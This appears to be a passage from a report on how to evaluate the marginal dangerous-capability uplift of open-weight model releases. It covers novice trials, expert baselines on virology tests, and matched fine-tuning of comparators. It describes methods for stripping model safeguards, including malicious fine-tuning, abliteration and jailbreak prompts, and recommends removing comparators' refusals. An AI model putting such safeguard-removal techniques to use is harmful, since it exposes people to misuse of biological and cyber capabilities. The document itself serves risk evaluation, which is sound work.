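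Some critics thought the trial had tested the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts will reach dangerous abilities with AI before novices do. If that is right, a control group of beginners is a poor choice even in a large, careful trial.

### An online trial with much larger gains

SecureBio and the data company Scale AI tested novices on written and programming tasks instead, and the results look very different. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people for eight sets of biology tasks and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, did the question-and-answer tasks, switching between search alone and search with AI from one task to the next. The other 47 had a technical background and could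 program, and typically did one long coding task under a single condition.

With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 points that made it roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, like those on CAISI's ability scale, and not of success rates.

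The individual results show how much the choice of measure matters. In this table, the first two rows are success rates from the laboratory trial, and the rest are average scores from the online trial.

| Task | Search alone | Search plus AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point | 0.79 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +14 points | 1.25 |
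| Virology troubleshooting questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | +23 points | 5.4 |
| Questions about human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | +31 points | 4.0 |
| Long virology design task (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% | −5 points | 0.92 |

By ratio, AI helped most with the virology questions. By absolute difference, it helped more with the questions about human pathogens.

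AI users did better on every one of the eight sets except the design task in the last row. Everyone who attempted that task received a published paper central to it, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search the literature. The evidence for this is weak, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If they are right, though, AI helped on the other sets partly by finding and summarising the right sources, and it would help someone less if they already had a good reading list. Changing what the control group gets can therefore make a model look more or less useful.

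AI alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices using AI scored 42.2%. The model's own score would therefore have overstated how much AI helped the novices.

The trial also gives some evidence about how freely attackers could use closed models in 2025. Almost 90% of the AI users gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, which weakens the case that keeping those models closed kept attackers from accessing their biological knowledge.

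### Search engines that answer with AI

Both trials had to stop the control group from using AI, which is harder now that search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including these answers, on participants' devices and on the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI answers, but could not rule out that some of them used AI elsewhere.

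When AI leaks into the control group, the measured uplift shrinks:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − share of the control group that gets the full benefit of AI)

Suppose 20% of people succeed with ordinary search and 30% with a model. If 3 in 10 people in the control group get the same help from AI answers, the control group's success rate rises to 23%. The measured difference falls from 10 points to 7, and the ratio from 1.5 to 1.3. In the Active Site trial, AI use in the control group was too small to matter much. Even if all four people had received the full benefit, the measured effect would have been only about 5% too low.

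Blocking AI answers in search results makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic, since few attackers would switch them off. If the answers stay on, the trial measures what a model adds to the AI already built into search, so the baseline is close to a post-AI one. Blocking them brings the control group closer to a pre-AI baseline, such as OpenAI's "tools available in 2021", but doesn't fully recreate it, because the web now has many pages written with AI and no firewall can filter them all out.

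Researchers should choose between the two kinds of search according to the claim they want to make, and state which they chose, because "internet access" no longer describes a control group adequately. A trial with enough participants could include both. At a minimum, researchers should log the control group's searches and report how often an AI answer appeared.

### Few trials of open-weight models

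Almost all of this evidence comes from closed models. The Active Site and Anthropic trials used only closed models, and the main models in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial were also closed. Gopal and colleagues tested a fine-tuned open-weight model but had no control group. Meta compared Llama 3 with the internet, but Llama 3 is far less capable than today's open-weight models. The gpt-oss study used malicious fine-tuning but had no group of novices. None of these studies compared people using a maliciously fine-tuned open-weight model with people using search alone.

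Most developers of open-weight models have not run their own human uplift trials. In July 2025, a table from the Future of Life Institute listed such a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic, and none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). It leaves out Meta's work on Llama 3, possibly because the table covered only recent models.

A developer can use results from closed models if its own model has similar abilities. The Active Site participants could use o3, and fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. It is therefore reasonable to guess, but not to conclude, that gpt-oss would not have helped novices finish the laboratory tasks much more often either.

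The same trial is much weaker evidence about an open-weight model released in late 2026. The best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only months, so they are probably more capable than the models participants used in the summer of 2025. Trials are also slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. A developer that releases the weights before running a trial can use the result only for its next model.

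### A trial with three groups

Even a well-run trial with two groups can't separate what the candidate model adds from the help people could already get from another downloadable model. Raman and colleagues suggest that testers who want to know a release's marginal risk could compare the model with other available models as well as with the web.

A third group makes both comparisons possible in one trial. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 300 novices to three groups of 100. All have the same internet access, with AI answers blocked. The first group has nothing else, the second has the best existing open-weight model, and the third has the candidate. The developer has fine-tuned both models with equal effort. The success rates are 20% in the first group, 30% in the second and 33% in the third.

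| Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model against search | +10 points | −2 to +22 | 1.5 |
| Candidate against search | +13 points | +1 to +25 | 1.65 |
| Candidate against existing model | +3 points | −10 to +16 | 1.1 |

The candidate's success rate is 13 percentage points higher than that of search, but the existing model already provides 10 of those points. If 1,000 people attempted the task, about 200 would succeed with search, 300 with the existing model and 330 with the candidate. Releasing the candidate would therefore add 30 successes if everyone would otherwise have used the existing model, and 130 if they would otherwise have used only search.

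The candidate's lead over search is statistically significant and the existing model's is not, but the trial gives no good reason to think that only the candidate provides uplift. The two models differ by only 3 points, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

It doesn't show that the release is harmless either, because the candidate could be as much as 16 points better than the existing model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 33%, the developer would need about 3,800 people in each group, and Active Site had about 76. Detecting the 13-point lead over search would take only about 180 per group, so trials are much better at comparing a model with search than at comparing two similar models.

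A developer could narrow the gap by having each person try several conditions on different tasks, as ten participants in the online trial did, or by recording how far people get instead of only whether they finish. But for a difference as small as 3 points, most of the evidence will have to come from testing the models directly, where thousands of attempts are practical.

The third group also makes the result less sensitive to the search problem. Suppose the developer had left AI answers on, and those answers had raised the search group's success rate from 20% to 26% without helping people who already had a model. The candidate's lead over search would fall from 13 percentage points to 7, but its lead over the existing open-weight model would still be 3.

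## Comparing with human experts

Trials with novices are slow and need many participants, so developers often give the model a written test instead and compare its score with specialists' scores.

### The argument for an expert baseline

A beginner attempting a difficult biological project would normally need a specialist's advice, for example on why an experiment failed. A model that answers such questions as well as a specialist could provide that advice instead.

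An expert baseline is also fairly stable, since a competitor's release can't raise it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, that human performance changes less than the best AI score.

A high score implies a high risk only if two further assumptions hold. A beginner must be able to get the right answers out of the model and act on them, and a lack of knowledge must be what was stopping the beginner. Comparing the model's score with an expert's doesn't test either assumption.

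### How OpenAI built its expert scores

The gpt-oss study had expert baselines for four biology tests, and each one means something different.

| Test | Expert baseline |
|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 54%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert |
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | 80%, the score of the most common expert answer to each question |
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20%, an approximate expert score |
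| TroubleshootingBench | The 80th percentile of 12 people with PhDs, who answered 52 questions |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response, a test of long written answers. A tester who skipped the fine-tuning would have placed the model 20 points below the experts, because the released version refused to answer.

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues noticed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding errors in protocols. They created extra training examples for this skill, but the fine-tuned model still fell short of the baseline on ProtocolQA. They describe the model as very capable on the tacit-knowledge test.

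The choice of statistic can decide whether a model passes, so these results don't amount to a single finding about "expert level". Suppose 12 experts take a test and score 20, 24, 28, 30, 34, 36, 40, 42, 46, 50, 56 and 62%. Their average is 39% and their 80th percentile is about 49%. A model that scores 45% is above the average but below the 80th percentile. If the two best experts had not taken part, the 80th percentile would have been about 43%, and the same model would have passed.

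The average is also uncertain. With 12 people whose scores vary this much, its 95% interval runs from about 31% to 47%, so the tester couldn't be confident that the model was better than a typical expert.

Taking the most common answer sets a higher standard because it combines the panel's knowledge. Suppose five experts answer two-option questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 84% of the time. A model that scored 75% would outperform every individual expert but still fall below the baseline. Real experts share some misconceptions, so the advantage of a panel is usually smaller.

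A demanding baseline makes it easier for a developer to report that its model falls short. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the 80th percentile on ProtocolQA, but this doesn't show that it was worse than a typical specialist.

ProtocolQA also has a problem that better expert scores can't fix. Ho and Berg point out that its questions use public protocols with artificial errors inserted, whereas a real attacker could look up the correct version. Wallace and colleagues stopped their model from cheating by blocking its browser from certain sources, such as a site that hosts protocols. The block was necessary to measure the model's skill, but it made the test less like an attacker's situation. TroubleshootingBench is better in this respect because its protocols are unpublished.

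### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known comparison between AI models and experts in biology. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative about biological risk than ProtocolQA because it tests practical knowledge relevant to working with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, even with internet access.

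That score is low partly because of the marking. Each question typically has four to ten statements, and a respondent gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If an expert judges each statement correctly 75% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the expert gets a five-statement question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). A model that judges 88% of statements correctly would score 53%. A 13-point advantage on single statements becomes a 29-point advantage on whole questions, so a score twice as high doesn't mean the model knows twice as much virology.

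Models overtook the experts quickly. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the full test.

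In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test and did better than every expert who had taken it. Among the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before.

Open-weight models have also scored higher than the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open models on four SecureBio tests.

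| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 open models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only questions | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | Not comparable |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| Rare, advanced biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

Beam's 52% and GPT-5.5's 52.0% on the VCT aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5's score is from the full test with images, while Reflection AI tested Beam on the 107 text-only questions from a later version. In the other rows, different organisations tested Beam and GPT-5.5, so small differences mean little.

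All 13 open models beat the expert reference on the human-pathogen test, scoring from 48.3% to 61%. They included gpt-oss-120b, which was by then 15 months old. Beating experts therefore no longer distinguishes a new model from the ones people can already download.

### Experience and hours in cybersecurity

The gpt-oss study had no measured expert score in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues expected that a professional could solve all the simulated networks and most of the capture-the-flag challenges. This estimate was enough to show that the model was far behind, because the model could not complete any of the networks without hints. It would have been too vague if the model had performed at close to a professional's level.

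Testers can instead label each task with the experience or time a person would need, as AISI does for its short tasks and cyber ranges. On the short tasks, apprentice level means roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, and practitioner level means three to ten.

These labels describe the task, so they support a narrower claim than a measured expert score would. When Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, it did a job that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. This doesn't make it as good as an expert, who might succeed every time.

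A task that is hard for people may be easy for a model. Cybench bases its difficulty levels on how quickly people solved each challenge in competitions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assessed an open-weight coding model, warns that these levels don't always match how difficult the challenges are for AI models. Meta's model and two of the three comparison models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones.

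The evidence for this mismatch is limited, because each of those three models solved only one of eight hard challenges. A model may solve one "expert" task because that task happens to suit it, and AISI's short tasks also include only eight at expert level. Testers should therefore report how many tasks a model solves at each level instead of naming the hardest task it solved.

### Whether the experts had a fair test

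Experts who are short of time, lack their usual tools or have no reason to try hard will score below their real ability. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a baseline built this way is too low and can lead developers to overstate a model's risk.

If the experts were rushed, a model's win over them is weaker evidence of its ability than it seems. A loss is more reassuring than it looks, because the model would probably have lost by more to experts who had enough time.

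The VCT experts had internet access, which answers part of the objection. Weak motivation is harder to rule out, and under the marking scheme even small lapses lower scores considerably. In the earlier calculation, an expert who was right about 80% of statements instead of 75% would have scored 33% instead of 24%. That expert would still have been well behind the best models, but the gap would have been much smaller.

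A virologist who has spent a career on one family of viruses may do badly on questions about another, so SecureBio often gives experts only a subset of its questions. This is fairer to the experts, but they and the model may then answer different sets of questions, and one set may be easier than the other.

A better method is to compare the model with each expert on only the questions that expert answered. This can still mislead when an expert answers very few questions. On SecureBio's test of rare, advanced biology, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

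Breadth also matters because a complex project may need several specialities, and a beginner can ask a capable model about all of them. An expert's low score outside their narrow field may measure their skill unfairly, but it reflects how many people the beginner would have to consult without the model.

### From a test score to a novice in a laboratory

Like the critics of the gpt-oss study, some sceptics of AI-enabled biological weapons object that written tests leave out physical skills. Ho and Berg consider this objection and also the objection that making such weapons would require a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

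They think both objections have some force but may be overstated. Experts in synthetic virology don't seem to treat physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Some practical knowledge that people rarely write down can still be put into words, and a test like the VCT can measure it. Many people already have access to laboratories.

Models can now do some work beyond answering questions. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on a set of SecureBio tasks that included writing code for a laboratory robot. This is better evidence of practical ability than a multiple-choice score, although it doesn't show that the model could guide a beginner through hands-on lab work.

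Beating experts on a test also doesn't measure how much a model would help a novice. In the Active Site trial, novices with access to o3 were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than those without it.

Reflection AI's own small trial also suggests that outscoring experts on tests may not mean a model can help novices do well. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. Both models had scored far above the experts on SecureBio's tests, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero.

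Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial was too small to establish this and had no group without AI. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, which may have been chance or may show what a more able novice could do.

Novices do much better when the task is a written test. In the online trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. So beginners can get expert-level answers from a model, at least when someone gives them clear questions. They may struggle more when they have to work out what to ask.

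### What to report about the experts

Readers can judge these objections only if the developer describes how it tested the experts. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the following:

- **The people.** The developer should state how many experts took part, what they specialise in, what qualifications or experience they have, and how it recruited them. Recruiting everyone from one research group could bias the result.
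- **The scores.** It should give a suitable statistic, such as the average, with a measure of uncertainty, and explain why it chose that statistic.
- **The differences between the tests.** It should disclose whether experts answered fewer questions than the model, or only questions in their own fields.
- **The conditions.** It should report how much time the experts had and typically used, which tools they could use, and how it motivated them, for example with bonuses for high scores.

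For more detailed guidance, McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to a 2025 checklist for human baselines by Wei and colleagues. Drawing on that work, they recommend that researchers calculate in advance how many experts they need, use an interface that suits people as well as models, and, in many cases, give experts conditions similar to those of a potential attacker.

The gpt-oss study meets only part of this standard. For TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues give the number of experts, their fields and their minimum laboratory experience, and say that models answered the same 52 questions. They don't say how they recruited the experts, what the experts were paid, how long the experts had to answer or what tools the experts could use.

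Reflection AI gives even less detail for the VCT. It reports that experts scored 21.1%, but not how many experts there were or how much time they had. SecureBio developed the test, but McCaslin and colleagues want developers to include this information even when another organisation tested the experts.

### When most models beat the experts

McCaslin and colleagues accept that an expert score may no longer be useful once less capable models already score far above it. A developer that leaves it out should explain why and offer another reference point, such as a stronger AI model or a score that a panel of specialists has agreed would be worrying.

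They also share the concern that small gains over other models can add up to a dangerous level of ability. An old expert score can help reveal this buildup. On the human-pathogen test, Beam beat GLM-5.2 by 0.3 points, so its release added almost nothing on that measure, but both models scored about twice the expert reference. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its policy means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. If all these models improved together, that rating would stay the same no matter how far they exceeded the experts.

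Expert scores also remain useful for assessing models that fall below them. Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous. If a thoroughly fine-tuned model scores well below ordinary specialists, that is therefore evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested. The leading open-weight models no longer score low enough on the VCT to provide this evidence.

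For a model above the baseline, testers should also consider attackers who already have training. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, which often gave high-level direction while withholding practical details. SecureBio judged that the missing details probably limit the help available to novices, but that the direction may still help experienced people identify obstacles and choose a line of research. With an open-weight model, an attacker could train away the refusals and get the practical details too. To measure that danger, testers would have to compare experts working with and without the model.

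## Giving every model in the comparison the same treatment

Even a sensible baseline can give a misleading result if testers prepare the models differently. If they spend weeks fine-tuning the candidate but run the comparator as downloaded, part of the difference between the scores comes from the testers' work. To avoid this, they need matched elicitation, which means putting the same effort into bringing out each model's ability.

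### Four comparisons between two models

Suppose a candidate scores 52 on a test as released and 60 after MFT. An existing open-weight model scores 50 as released and would score 57 if the testers fine-tuned it with the same effort. They can then calculate the candidate's lead in four ways:

| | Comparator as released (50) | Comparator after fine-tuning (57) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate as released (52) | +2 | −5 |
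| Candidate after fine-tuning (60) | +10 | +3 |

Testers who fine-tune only the candidate will report a lead of 10 points, which has two parts:

lead over the untuned comparator = lead over the tuned comparator + comparator's gain from tuning

Of the 10 points, the candidate adds 3, and anyone could already have gained the other 7 by fine-tuning the older model.

The 3-point lead applies to an attacker who can fine-tune either model. The 2-point lead applies to people who use the models as downloaded. The 5-point deficit applies to the first days after a release, when fine-tuned copies of the older model are circulating and nobody has modified the new one yet. A developer that reported only the 5-point deficit would hide a real increase, because the candidate leads by 3 points once someone fine-tunes it.

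The 10-point lead doesn't reflect a choice that a likely attacker would face, since someone able to fine-tune the candidate could usually fine-tune the older model too. It is still useful as an upper limit on the 3-point lead.

Testers should put equal effort into finding good training settings for each model. The settings themselves can differ, because settings that suit one model may damage another. Suppose results vary across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 40 settings will then score about 4.3 points above the average one. If testers tried 40 settings on the candidate and only one on the comparator, the candidate would lead by about 4.3 points on average, even if the two models were identical.

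### OpenAI's defence of unequal fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues explain that they fine-tuned only gpt-oss because they did not have the capacity to do the same for every comparator.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss includes two of the four comparisons. The first compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with other models as released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that at least one existing model came close to matching fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. The second compared gpt-oss with its rivals without malicious fine-tuning on either side, and the result was similar. The study did not compare the models with malicious fine-tuning on both sides.

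OpenAI argues that this imbalance makes its conclusion cautious, because most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss and should have made its measured lead larger than its real lead. If the measured lead is small, the real one must be smaller.

This is a good argument for the claim that gpt-oss adds little, but it depends on how well the testers brought out the candidate's own ability:

true lead = measured lead + ability missed in the candidate − ability missed in the comparator

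In the example, the testers measured a lead of 10 points but underestimated the comparator by 7 points. If they had also underestimated the candidate by 8 points, perhaps because their training data was too narrow, the true lead would be 11 points, above the supposed upper limit of 10.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge one way this could have happened with gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology material out of the model's training data, and an attacker who put it back might gain more than fine-tuning alone can provide. They also have some evidence against a large effect. The training data for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini did not have the same reduction in biology material, yet o4-mini did no better than gpt-oss on biology tests after the team removed both models' refusals.

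Outside reviewers concentrated on the candidate model. METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. None of the six most urgent was to fine-tune the comparators. METR's task was to help determine whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss above the High threshold, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication.

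The defence is weaker for TroubleshootingBench, the biology test on which gpt-oss had a significant lead, because an upper limit is reassuring only if it is small. The true lead could be anything up to the measured one, and a comparator could even have come out ahead if it had gained enough from fine-tuning. The original gpt-oss also led, but that comparison may not have been equal either. According to the model card, every version of gpt-oss had web browsing on another test, of long written answers, and the other open-weight models did not. If the same was true of TroubleshootingBench, browsing may explain part of the lead, but probably not much, because the test's protocols were not online.

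The defence also leaves open whether DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 would have reached OpenAI's High threshold after MFT. Anyone estimating the absolute risk from open-weight models would want to know this, and so would the next developer to use one of these three as a baseline. Critics of the release need those results too, because gpt-oss's lead over untuned models probably overstates the risk it added.

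OpenAI tried to fill part of this gap by testing Perplexity Deep Research as a stand-in for an open-weight model with browsing. This took little effort and gave a rough idea, but outsiders don't know exactly what Perplexity changed. The public statements that Wallace and colleagues cite to link the product to DeepSeek R1 date from January and February 2025, before R1-0528 came out, so the stand-in may have used an older model than the one in the main comparison. Perplexity also built the product to answer research questions in general, so its results don't show what someone could achieve by training R1 specifically for biology.

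SecureBio gave R1-0528 itself a browser, which is a closer match. But OpenAI reports that the software connecting R1 to the web made the results somewhat less certain. Partly for this reason, OpenAI ran further comparisons of its own and found Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

In the 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they describe the same comparisons but write that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The later conclusion is about a difference between models, so it depends more on the argument that the imbalance erred on the side of caution.

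### Studies that treated several models alike

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) is one example of matched treatment. It subjected 21 open-weight models to the same nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each pairing of a model with an attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. From the versions that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the researchers selected the one that complied most with harmful requests.

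The limit on lost ability matters because harsh fine-tuning can leave a model willing to answer anything but too damaged to be useful. It also has to be the same for every model. Under Hossain and colleagues' 10% limit, at least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they relaxed the limit to 20%, compliance rose further, especially for two small Qwen3 models.

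The scale measures how willing, specific and convincing the answers are, not whether they would work. Most of the models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although some tests included models with 32 and 70 billion. A developer comparing dangerous capabilities can therefore copy the study's design but can't use its scores as a baseline.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and compared each model's dangerous biochemical and cyber capabilities before and after. The difference grew with model size.

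Testers therefore can't correct for an untuned comparator by adding a fixed number of points to its score. DeepSeek R1 is much larger than gpt-oss-120b, so if the same pattern holds for these models, removing refusals would raise R1's score more, and gpt-oss's real lead was smaller than the measured one. This would support OpenAI's argument, but only fine-tuning both models the same way could confirm it.

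### Refusals, tools and budgets

Two models can receive unequal treatment even if nobody fine-tunes either of them. Refusals are a common cause, because most tests score a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model does equally well on the questions it answers and those it refuses:

reported score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

Suppose a comparator scores 50% and refuses 20% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest is 62.5% (50 ÷ 0.8). A candidate that scores 60% after testers remove its refusals appears to lead by 10 points but is probably slightly weaker. The correction is approximate, since the refused questions may be harder. METR asked OpenAI to report how many failures were due to refusals and how many to a lack of ability, and a developer should report the same breakdown for every model in the comparison.

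Jailbreaking the comparator is only a partial solution. On the long-answer biology test, OpenAI trained the refusals out of gpt-oss but used jailbreak prompts on the other open-weight models. A jailbreak can make a model comply but also make its answers worse. When CAISI tried public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, they often reduced the relevant detail in its responses. If the same happened in OpenAI's test, the other models' scores understate what those models could do with their refusals removed.

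Withholding a browser from a baseline model would distort a comparison much more in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, browsing was one of the main reasons that fine-tuned gpt-oss improved. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

A model with a browser may find the answers to the test. For the cyber challenges, OpenAI used o3 to list websites that had published solutions, then blocked those sites and almost any page that named a challenge. On two of the biology tests, a program also flagged suspicious browsing, and staff checked every flagged case.

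All the models need the same protection against finding test answers online. If a comparator finds 12 answers online that it would otherwise have got wrong on a 200-question test, its score rises by 6 percentage points and the candidate's lead shrinks by the same amount. Unlike failing to fine-tune the comparator, this error makes the candidate look safer to release than it is.

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. METR reports that an early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. Retesting only the candidate would have meant comparing its corrected score with inflated scores for the other models.

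Differences in the number of attempts can create an even larger false gap. In its cyber challenges, OpenAI reported the chance that a model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 (1 − 0.9¹²). Comparing that figure with another laboratory's single-attempt score would make two equally good models look 62 percentage points apart.

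Limits on tokens need similar care, especially for agents that repeatedly reread their earlier work. CAISI uses a weighted count:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × new input + 0.02 × total input

A run with 400,000 tokens of output, 1 million of new input and 15 million of total input would count as 930,000 weighted tokens. That is within CAISI's limit of 1 million for its capture-the-flag test but over its limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a software test. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in budgets, prompts and supporting software. A candidate's score from one laboratory and a comparator's from another may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

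Raising a limit is one way to check whether it is distorting the comparison. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its short cyber tasks, then repeated the comparison with 50 million per task and a larger set of tasks. The same closed models were still the closest matches for the open-weight ones, so the lower limit probably did not cause the result.

Even the wording of the prompt can affect the comparison. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies how to lay out an answer, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 was within about 2 points of the best model on each of those tests, so a different prompt might have led to a clear gap in the reported scores.

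### Safeguard settings in government tests

Closed models add another complication, because they have external safeguards as well as trained refusals, and testers have to decide which to leave on. The government tests and the gpt-oss study handled this differently:

| Test | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | Helpful-only o3 | Refusals trained out of gpt-oss; jailbreaks for the others where needed |
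| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | External safeguards off, trained refusals kept | Trained refusals kept |
| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not specified | Trained refusals kept; repeated attempts at refused tasks |
| UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3 | External safeguards off | Kimi K3 with its own safeguards, which did not stop it attempting the tasks |

CAISI tested every model with its trained refusals in place and no external filters. These settings are reasonable for comparing the models' abilities, but an attacker using a closed service has to deal with filters, and an attacker with downloaded weights can remove the refusals. CAISI did not test any version that had undergone abliteration, a method of removing refusals by editing a model's weights. Its closed-model scores may therefore be higher than attackers can achieve, and its open-weight scores lower. Both errors would make the gap between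 the two look wider than it is for an attacker.

The size of the second error depends on the test. GLM-5.2 never refused on the 10 ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards, so removing its refusals would probably have added little to its score there. It did refuse some sensitive biology questions, so a test of dangerous biological knowledge under the same settings could considerably understate its ability.

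AISI's judgement that it only slightly underestimated the open-weight models is plausible if an attacker would improve only the prompts and tools. It may not hold for an attacker who can afford extensive further training, which AISI did not try. AISI's estimate of the lag is best treated as a measurement of open-weight models roughly as people download them.

Where a model runs can also affect its score. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that Z.ai's service might give different results. CAISI used a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to offer the same one to customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a configuration error had made the model much worse. UK AISI and CAISI could not run Kimi K3 on their own servers in July because its weights were not yet public.

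### When matched fine-tuning costs too much

Full matched fine-tuning can be expensive. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend a seven-figure sum on computing, so giving three comparators the same treatment might cost several million dollars. A developer that can't afford this should still do the following:

1. **Remove the best comparator's refusals.** This is usually the cheap part. OpenAI brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero with only mild adjustment of the training settings, and the model kept its general ability. Testers can also use a modified copy that someone else has already published. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US Military Academy, found that abliterated open-weight models had almost no guardrails left. Testers should check that the copy hasn't lost much general ability, for example with the 10% limit from TamperBench.
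2. **Match everything except the specialised training.** All the models should have the same tools, blocked websites, number of attempts and token limits. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from browsing and the removal of refusals, so these first two steps would have eliminated much of the imbalance in that study.
3. **Fine-tune one comparator on a small budget.** The developer should choose the strongest one and give the candidate a separate run on the same budget. If the comparator gains 4 points and the candidate 5, the developer has some reason to expect that the comparator would also benefit from a full-sized run. It can't assume that the gains would stay so close.
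4. **Report the remaining lead as an upper limit.** The developer should state how many points the comparator would have to gain from full fine-tuning to erase the lead, and how many the candidate gained. In the example at the start of this section, the comparator would need 10 points and the candidate gained 8, so most of the lead could be due to unequal treatment. The developer should also say how thoroughly it tested the candidate, because the limit is too low if it missed more of the candidate's ability than of the comparator's.

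## Turning a score difference into a claim about uplift

Even when testers have treated two models alike, all they have is a difference between two scores. Getting from there to a claim about what a release would change takes five steps:

1. Calculate the difference.
2. Put an interval around it, to show how far chance could have moved it.
3. Compare the interval with a margin, the largest difference the developer is prepared to accept.
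4. Estimate how much a difference of that size would change people's success at the real task.
5. Estimate how much that would change the risk of harm.

*evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, points out that testers still tend to report scores without error bars, even though scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

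### The interval around a 10-point lead

Suppose a candidate scores 60% and the best existing open-weight model scores 50% on a test of 52 questions, the size of OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

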